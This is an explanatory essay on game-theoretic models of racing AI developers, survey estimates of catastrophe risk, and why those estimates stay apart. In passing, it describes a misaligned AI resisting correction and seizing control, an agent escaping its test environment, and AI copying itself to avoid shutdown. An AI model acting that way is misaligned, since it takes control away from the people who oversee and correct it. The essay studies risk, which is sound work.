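# Divergent beliefs about catastrophe risk among racing AI developers

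## How does a belief about catastrophe become a decision to race?

Frontier AI developers are the companies and states that build the most capable AI systems and choose how fast to advance them. The best-known companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while writers on geopolitics usually treat the United States and China as the two developers that matter. Developers compete because being first may bring markets, influence over technical standards and military power. They also have reason to fear what they are building. In 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

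A one-sentence statement leaves plenty of room for developers to disagree about the risk. One may put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred and another at one in four, and each has to guess what the other thinks. Researchers who study how such disagreement affects a race mostly use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

The catastrophe at issue would come from misaligned AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a system aligned if it acts as its users and designers intend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every kind of cognitive work.) A misaligned system pursues other goals, and because power and resources help with almost any goal, a capable enough one might resist correction and take control away from people. This would harm every developer, including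 the one that won the race.

A developer that tries to avoid catastrophe by testing a system before release, deploying it in stages and doing research that might align it will move more slowly than one that skips these steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a less obvious problem with haste. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it for safety research, before a more powerful one replaces it. Advocates of speed reply that alignment research needs powerful systems to work on, so slowing down delays safety too. That may well be true of some technical work, but it applies little to legislation or treaties, which take time however good the AI is. A race, then, is competition in which going faster raises both a developer's chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe. The formal models assume how much one rises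 with the other rather than measuring it.

### True risk, believed risk and beliefs about rivals

"The risk" can refer to three different quantities. The true risk, which nobody knows, is the actual probability of catastrophe given how the developers behave. Each developer has its own believed risk, written p, which is the probability it assigns to catastrophe. The third quantity is a developer's belief about a rival's belief, such as what OpenAI thinks Anthropic thinks the risk is.

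The true risk of catastrophe governs what happens to everyone once the systems exist, but it has no direct influence on anybody's choice. Roussel and colleagues make this point about states, which decide based on the danger they perceive, whatever the actual danger. The risk a developer believes in determines how it ranks the possible outcomes. Its belief about its rival's belief shapes its forecast of what the rival will do, and that forecast can matter as much as the ranking.

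A developer is an optimist if it believes the risk is lower than its rivals do, and a pessimist if it believes the risk is higher. Neither term implies that the belief is wrong. If the true risk is 10%, a developer that believes 10% is correct but is still the optimist in a race against one that believes 30%.

### A race between two developers

A small example shows how these beliefs turn into choices. Its numbers are invented for illustration and estimate nothing about the real world.

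Two developers each choose, once and at the same time, whether to race or hold back. Holding back means developing carefully, which still produces the prize, worth 1. The developers split it equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. These shares are averages, so 0.9 could also mean a 90% chance of winning the whole prize. If neither races, there is no risk. If either races, a developer believes catastrophe will follow with probability p. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each developer loses a further L, set to 1 here.

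For simplicity, the model here assumes that one racer creates as much danger as two, which is known in this subject as risk set by the fastest, and that p does not depend on who is racing. Real developers may not share the second assumption. In Time in 2023, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described people on thin ice. One of them knows that sprinting could drown everybody, but expects to sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway. Someone who thinks like that believes the risk is higher if Bob sprints than if they do.

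With probability 1 − p there is no catastrophe and a lone racer collects 0.9. With probability p there is a catastrophe, and it collects nothing and loses 1. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.9(1 − p) − p, or 0.9 − 1.9p. The same steps give the other payoffs.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | If p = 0.10 | If p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
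| Race | Hold back | 0.9 − 1.9p | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Race | Race | 0.5 − 1.5p | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Hold back | Race | 0.1 − 1.1p | −0.01 | −0.23 |

Suppose first that the rival races. The developer's expected payoff is then 0.5 − 1.5p from racing and 0.1 − 1.1p from holding back. The difference is 0.4(1 − p), so racing is better unless the developer is certain of catastrophe. The rival's racing already creates the full danger, so holding back would give up most of the prize without making catastrophe any less likely.

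Suppose instead that the rival holds back. Now the developer's own choice decides whether there is any risk at all. With L left as a letter, racing alone beats sharing the prize in safety if

0.9(1 − p) − pL > 0.5, which rearranges to p < 0.4/(0.9 + L).

With L = 1, the right-hand side is 0.4/1.9, or about 0.21. This is the racing threshold, the believed risk above which a developer prefers to hold back if its rival does. The numerator, 0.4, is what a developer gains by racing when its rival is cautious (0.9 instead of 0.5). The denominator, 1.9, is what it would lose in a catastrophe, the 0.9 it had won plus a further loss of 1.

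The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a catastrophe did no harm beyond the loss of the prize (L = 0), the threshold would be 0.44. If a catastrophe were nine times as bad as the whole prize is good (L = 9), it would be 0.04. A smaller reward for racing alone also lowers the threshold. With L = 1, reducing that reward from 0.9 to 0.7 brings it down to about 0.12. Two developers can therefore agree on p and still choose differently, because one has more to gain or fears the loss more.

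### The same race as two different games

When p is below 0.21, the example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. At p = 0.10, a developer whose rival holds back gets 0.71 by racing and 0.50 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 0.35 by racing and −0.01 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 0.35 each, although they would each get 0.50 if both held back. Neither can put much trust in the other's promise to hold back, because whoever makes it would gain by breaking it.

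When p is above 0.21, the example becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. At p = 0.30, a developer facing a cautious rival gets 0.50 by holding back and only 0.33 by racing, so it holds back if it is sure the other will. If the rival races, it races too, because racing gets it 0.05 and holding back gets it −0.23. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither developer gains by changing course alone. Both do far better under mutual restraint, but doubt about whether the other will hold back can be enough to make them both race.

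In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties or some other change in the payoffs, because each developer wants to cheat. In an assurance game, it mainly needs verification, so that each developer can see that the other is holding back.

If one developer puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.10 and the other at 0.30, and each knows the other's estimate, both race. The optimist races because it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The pessimist thinks it is in an assurance game and would hold back if the optimist did, but it knows the optimist will race, so it races too. By its own estimate, its payoff is 0.05, whereas mutual restraint would have given it 0.50. Negotiation could easily go wrong. The pessimist would propose inspections, because they are all it would need to hold back itself, but the optimist could accept every inspection and still prefer to race.

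Two developers can end up racing even when neither is optimistic, if each mistakenly thinks the other is. For example, if both put the probability of catastrophe at 0.30 but each believes the other puts it at 0.10, both will race.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma and a reply

Published arguments about which game the AI race resembles depend on the same threshold. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a country at the baseline pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. If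 either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophe and other shared dangers.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country facing a baseline rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected value by accelerating, but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game above. Against an accelerating rival, c applies whether or not the country accelerates, so accelerating is always better. Setting A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0.1 makes the gain 0.4, which is also the numerator of the threshold in the running example.

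The report covers two cases, though its title names only one. In the first, a single round of the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. According to the report, cooperation can still hold in that case if the race lasts many rounds and AI yields some return before AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if steady development earns more in the meantime than sprinting past a steady rival does, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

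In August 2026, a philosophy teacher replied with an essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The essay criticizes a wider public argument, including a claim by Hunter Ash, a critic of AI-safety thinking, that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but Ash argued that building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds.

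In the essay's model, both sides get zero if nobody builds superintelligence. Winning is worth W, losing to a rival's aligned system is worth −W, and doom costs each side kW. A side that builds alone, with probability p of doom, expects (1 − p)W − pkW. This is better than the zero it would get from a mutual pause only if p is below 1/(1 + k). Ash's 50% threshold is therefore correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Above the threshold, a mutual pause is stable without any retaliation, though the essay concedes that verification remains the hard part. The difficulty of verification matters because a rival building in secret was one of Ash's main worries.

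The two titles contradict each other, but the two models agree. Both have a threshold that separates a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, and the dispute is over which side of it the developers are on. The essay places them above it, based on their public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, which is above the threshold if doom is more than nine times as bad as victory is good. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the probability is not zero, which doesn't show which side he is on.

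The value of winning is also debatable. One reader of the essay objected that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad for a leader who expects superintelligence to shape the whole future, or who expects to escape death from old age. This would raise the line to 50% or higher for such a leader. The author also conceded that if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and p is very low, both sides may prefer racing together to pausing together, in which case neither label fits.

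Other researchers arrive at the assurance game from different assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from a common reason for wanting to race, the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that the same belief makes a race extremely dangerous, and that states therefore face a "trust dilemma". In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

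Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise the payoffs. At first, a developer gets 3 if neither side races and 4 if it races alone. They later cut the 4 to 3, because a lead may be too small or too easy to steal to bring domination, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, a developer does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and still does better by racing if its rival races. Restraint becomes the better response to restraint only if racing alone is worth less than 3, which would be the case for a developer that believed the risk of catastrophe was high enough.

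On a gloomier reading, the fear of losing outweighs all of this. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as caught in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but race because they fear the other side's victory more. The phrase also appears in the full title of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model in which the first to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole market if the system is aligned. In the running example, this is the bad outcome of the assurance game, and it can happen. But the commentary presents ignoring the risk as rational, which is true only for a side that expects its rival to race. Even if a lone racer took the entire prize, the threshold in the example would rise only from 0.21 to 0.25. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that people who say they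 are racing, and are visibly going fast, may be wrong that going fast serves them.

### When danger rules racing out

In the running example, mutual racing stays stable no matter how high the believed risk is. Some richer models add a second, upper threshold of believed risk, above which mutual racing is no longer stable.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while a safety threshold, which can represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the leading system is at or below the threshold. Once it moves above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning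 that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but pacing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and when the danger is high only pacing is. A firm with a lead can make everyone safer by pausing until its rival catches up, and it will want to if the danger is great enough.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar order in a one-shot model of two states. They fix the chance of catastrophe at 15% if a racing state wins and vary the harm from losing control instead. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and how much capability it takes, their formulas give a lower threshold of about 1.6 times the value of victory and an upper threshold of about 8.9 times. Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. Above the upper one, each state pauses even if the other races, because only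 the winner's level of safety counts in this model, so a cautious state that still wins averts the danger. The running example has no upper threshold because a single racer is enough to create the whole risk.

### The assumption of a shared view

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face one known hazard. RAND assumes that its two countries have the same information and perceive the same benefits and risks. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost of losing control. The practice of treating the danger as the same for every racer goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Roussel and colleagues credit as the first formal model of AI developers cutting corners on safety to win.

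In that model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and skill and recklessness count about equally. If each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the chance drops to zero.

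The teams can differ in capability, and Armstrong and colleagues vary how much the teams know about capability. Surprisingly, more knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. But the teams always agree about the danger itself. They all accept that a given s means a disaster probability of exactly 1 − s, and they know that the others accept it too. Both RAND and Roussel and colleagues list differing perceptions as an extension for future work. The running example is a case of this extension, because the developers at 0.10 and 0.30 rank the outcomes of the same technology differently.

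## How far apart are estimates of the risk, and why do they stay apart?

The two developers in the running example put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 30%, but real estimates are much further apart. When Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues surveyed AI researchers in autumn 2023, the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. People who work for the leading developers, or sit on their boards, have given figures from just above zero to 70%. Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions, but much of it is real disagreement that has persisted despite serious attempts to resolve it through argument.

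### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the newest answers from a panel of human experts. The institute regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

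Those figures depend heavily on how fast AI advances. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasters at both ends of the range agreed that speed adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

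The 2023 survey reached far more people (2,778). One version of its main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

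Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts' survey framed the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four wordings produced similar medians, 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This is good evidence that small changes in wording matter little, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because all four versions asked about extinction or something like it.

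Who answers seems to matter more. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports a survey that asked nearly the same question of people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and their version of the question specified that AI advances would be unimpeded, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion in general.

Researchers have also begun asking AI models to estimate the risk, but their forecasts have not resolved the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026, that median was a 6% chance by 2050 of the kind of catastrophe the institute had asked its experts about, and the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 extinction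 question. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but made them less certain.

### Figures from inside the developers

Several people with senior positions at the developers have given much higher figures than the expert panel did. The most recent came in November 2026 from Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*. Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, drew wide publicity when he wrote on X that AI could kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects Hubinger's estimate and others from around the same time. The chief executives' figures are older, and the ones below come mostly from a list in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026).

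| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | November 2026 | About 20% | Misalignment ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | If developers build as fast as they can |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
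| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Before September 2026 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Before September 2026 | 10–30% | "Doom" | None given |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Before September 2026 | Above 0% | "Doom" | None given |

The last two columns show how little these estimates have in common. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody regulates or slows down, and Hubinger's 10% is a minimum, so the two researchers may disagree less than they appear to. Some of the estimates can still be compared. Hubinger gives at least a 10% chance that everyone dies by 2036, while the median expert on the institute's panel gives a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050. The panel's catastrophe is milder and has fourteen more years to happen,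 so anyone who shared Hubinger's view would have to give it more than a 10% chance.

Estimates also change as people repeat them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10–25%. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that this included deliberate misuse. By September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was describing Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Because the quoted statement wasn't specifically about extinction and covered more than misalignment, Amodei's estimate of the risk that matters for a race could be well below 25%.

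Amadori and colleagues list Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, at 50%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports a more recent figure of 10–20% for Hinton, along with his remark that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls catastrophe far less likely than nuclear war.

The table also shows a wide range of estimates within OpenAI. A model that assigns each developer a single believed risk has to use whatever belief guides the people who set the pace. A researcher who puts the risk at 70% may have no say in that pace, which may be set by a chief executive who has said only that the risk is "above zero".

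### Stated risk and the risk a developer acts on

In the running example, p is the probability of catastrophe if somebody races. The estimates that people in the industry call p(doom) are usually overall probabilities, which also reflect the speaker's guess about whether anyone will race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader thinks racing carries a 30% risk, careful development carries none, and there is a 50% chance that the race will continue. This leader's honest overall estimate would be 15%. A rival that mistook this for p would place the leader below the racing threshold of 21% and conclude that the leader would race against a cautious opponent. But the leader's p is 30%, so the leader would hold back if the rival did. Christiano's second figure is more useful to a rival than most because it is an estimate of the risk if developers go as fast as they can.

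People also have reasons to distort the estimates they state. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that forecasts can win attention, reputation or influence, and Shendruk argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and from the question of who profits. For a developer, a high estimate might impress investors with the power of the technology, attract researchers who care about safety, or support regulation that would also burden its rivals. A low estimate might reassure customers and keep regulators away. Since developers have incentives to err in either direction, we can't tell from the incentives whether a given estimate is too high or too low.

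If concern for their reputations kept people from giving high estimates publicly, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an online report of one anonymous survey, looked for this pattern and didn't find it. Three earlier anonymous surveys gave notably lower estimates than this one, so the choice of respondents probably affects the results far more than anonymity does.

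Sincere pessimists and people who exaggerate the risk can't be told apart by how they act during a race. Wilkins asks why anyone who believed Christiano's numbers would stay on the board of an AI company. But a board member might believe them and stay, thinking that resigning would remove one worried voice and change nothing else. Similarly, the pessimist in the running example races if it expects its rival to.

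### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk from several threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Neither group moved the other much, though enough discussion should have narrowed the gap if it came from people not having heard each other out. Some readers thought the participants hadn't had enough time with unfamiliar arguments.

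The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly, 11 of them sceptical about the risk and 11 concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

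The two groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but they often changed their estimates for reasons unrelated to the debate. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

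Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore had the participants look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, and concentrated on ones that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and estimated how much an answer would narrow the gap between their estimates. The median pair was 22.7 percentage points apart, and the researchers expected the answer to narrow that gap by 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

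Estimates of the risk stay apart partly for a mathematical reason. Consistent forecasters can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average, because they would already have adjusted them. So if two forecasters give the same odds on a question, its answer can't be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates of the risk. The gap can be expected to shrink only if they give different odds, so that one of them is more likely to be surprised. But experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about the next few years of AI while disagreeing about extinction.

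Rosenberg and colleagues also illustrate how much the answer to a fairly informative question might change one person's estimate of the risk. A sceptic who starts at 1% might move to 3.4% if the answer is alarming, which the sceptic considers 20% likely, and to 0.4% otherwise. In the running example, the racing threshold is 4% even if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as the prize is good, so a developer with this sceptic's beliefs would still race against a cautious rival after an alarming answer.

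The two groups agreed on more than one would guess from these numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. For a broader set of disasters, which included a huge fall in population or well-being, the sceptics put the chance of one happening within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. The groups differed mainly on timing. The concerned participants' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

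This disagreement rested on different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments that needed several steps of theory. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. One of the most informative questions for either group was whether its own peers would change their minds, which raises the possibility that people partly copy the beliefs of those around them.

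The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how often disagreement persists like this. It does show that people can spend time and effort on the disagreement, in good faith, and still not resolve it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, has since scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. This counts against the sceptics' assumption that AI would change the world slowly, though sceptics who misjudged the speed of AI could still be right about its danger.

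Superforecasters have moved closer to experts in their estimates of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and again in April or May 2026. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the difference.

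The two groups now hold similar views about serious accidents too. In the institute's next survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. So people can agree that AI will be enormously important and will probably do serious harm, but disagree about whether that harm would grow into a global catastrophe.

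### Do sceptics know the arguments?

A simpler explanation is that many experts have never studied the case for concern. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

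The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and they expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. People with the tool view usually also wanted AGI sooner.

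Respondents who were more familiar with safety research were also more concerned. Only 15% of those who were very familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who were very familiar with instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek things like resources and survival), 29% thought future AI would be a mere tool, compared with 41% of the rest. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name.

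Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the evidence is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of those invited to take the survey replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported it.

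Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of which were warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None of them clearly changed respondents' opinions. The sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject also barely changed their minds. These results suggest that explaining the arguments better would narrow the disagreement only a little.

Ignorance is an even less likely explanation among the frontier developers, since the heads of three of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the company Conjecture, divide expert opinion into three camps. The first expects AI to replace much human labour without overturning economics or geopolitics. The other two expect superintelligence soon, and agree that people couldn't regain control of it once it had goals of its own. The second camp thinks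 researchers will learn to control it in time, and that whoever builds it first will dominate the world. The third thinks they won't, and expects human extinction or permanent subjugation. Amadori and colleagues place many chief executives and researchers at leading AI companies in the second camp. If they are right, the dispute between developers is mostly about how hard alignment is, and nobody can settle that by direct observation before the systems exist.

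### Why exchanging estimates doesn't produce agreement

According to a famous argument, such disagreements shouldn't last. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two people must hold the same estimate if two conditions are met, even if they don't share the evidence behind their estimates. First, they must have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have received since. Second, their estimates must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

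Suppose two developers both start with a 20% estimate that the systems are dangerous. Each privately runs an independent test that raises an alarm with probability 80% if the systems are dangerous and 20% if they are safe. The first gets an alarm and raises its estimate to 50%, while the second gets none and lowers its estimate to about 6%. When they tell each other their new estimates, each can work out what the other's test found. The two results cancel out, so both return to 20%.

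Aumann's proof starts with all the situations consistent with what the two people publicly know. The first person's possible evidence divides these situations into groups. Because this person's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, so it also equals the average over the whole set. By the same reasoning, the second person's estimate equals the average over that set. The two share a prior, so they calculate the same average, and their estimates must be equal.

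Real developers don't meet the common-knowledge condition, because their leaders' estimates are vague, conditional in different ways and open to suspicion. Altman's "above zero", for example, conveys almost nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants came much closer to meeting it. They had weeks to compare forecasts and could explain each other's reasoning, yet the gap remained. This suggests that they lacked a common prior. The sceptics started from the slow pace of most historical change, and the concerned participants from the fate of less intelligent species. Neither starting point was private information that a better conversation could have revealed.

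Estimates may also stay apart because developers distrust each other's reasoning. The theorem assumes that each person trusts the other to reason correctly from the evidence. A developer that thinks its rival believes whatever suits its business will not treat the rival's optimism as evidence that the risk is low.

### Why more data may not produce it either

As shared evidence accumulates, people's starting estimates matter less and less, provided they agree about what each piece of evidence would mean. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, examines what happens when they don't agree.

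The two developers who both put the risk at 20% can come to disagree after seeing the same event, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment through a hole that engineers then repair. The first developer thinks such an escape is twice as likely if the systems are dangerously misaligned as if they are not, so it treats the escape as a warning. The second thinks the escape is equally likely in either case and treats it as a fixed bug. Both follow Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of these two likelihoods. The first developer's odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises its risk estimate to 33%, while the second's estimate stays at 20%.

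Before the incident, the two developers had the same estimate of the risk, just below the racing threshold of 21%. Now the first would hold back if the second did, but the second would race either way. If each knows the other's view, both race, as did the developers who estimated the risk at 10% and 30%.

One could hope that the developers would learn from experience how to read such incidents. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this by letting people be unsure what the signals mean, and show that disagreement can survive even an unlimited supply of shared data. Suppose that after thousands of tests both developers know that agents escape in exactly 30% of them. They still don't know whether 30% is what a dangerous system would produce or what a safe system with sloppy engineering would produce. In the long run, each developer's odds settle at

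final odds of danger = starting odds × (plausibility of a 30% rate if the systems are dangerous ÷ plausibility of a 30% rate if they are safe).

Both developers start with the same 20% estimate and see the same evidence, but each has already judged how plausible a 30% rate would be for dangerous systems and for safe ones. If the first developer thought it four times as plausible for dangerous systems, its estimate ends at 50%. If the second thought it half as plausible for dangerous systems, perhaps because it expected them to hide their intentions during tests, its estimate ends at 11%. Further tests only confirm the 30% rate, so neither estimate changes again.

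In the model, this kind of lasting disagreement arises when each person thinks any rate could occur whether or not the systems are dangerous. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that a vanishingly small doubt about how to read the signals can leave a large disagreement, although other forms of small doubt leave almost none. Their result shows that people who reason correctly can disagree forever, but it doesn't show how often they do.

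Rosenberg and colleagues' participants read evidence differently. The questions that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while alignment research mattered most to the concerned group. A finding of dangerous abilities in METR's tests would have worried the sceptics, and years without one would have reassured the concerned group. But on many of the other questions, evidence that would have settled one group's doubts would have barely changed the other group's view.

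## Do developers copy one another's judgement of the risk?

In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, members of each camp may have agreed partly because they copied one another. If AI developers also take their view of the risk partly from each other, several of them could agree that a system is safe based on only one or two tests.

### How a cascade starts

An information cascade is a series of decisions in which people copy earlier decisions instead of acting on their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens even among people who reason perfectly and decide one after another whether to adopt something new. Its example applies easily to developers that decide in turn whether to release the same new kind of AI system.

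Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each developer runs its own test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. A developer gains as much from releasing a safe system as it loses from releasing a dangerous one, so it releases the system if it thinks the system is more likely to be safe than dangerous, and flips a coin if it thinks the two are equally likely. It can see what earlier developers decided but not their test results.

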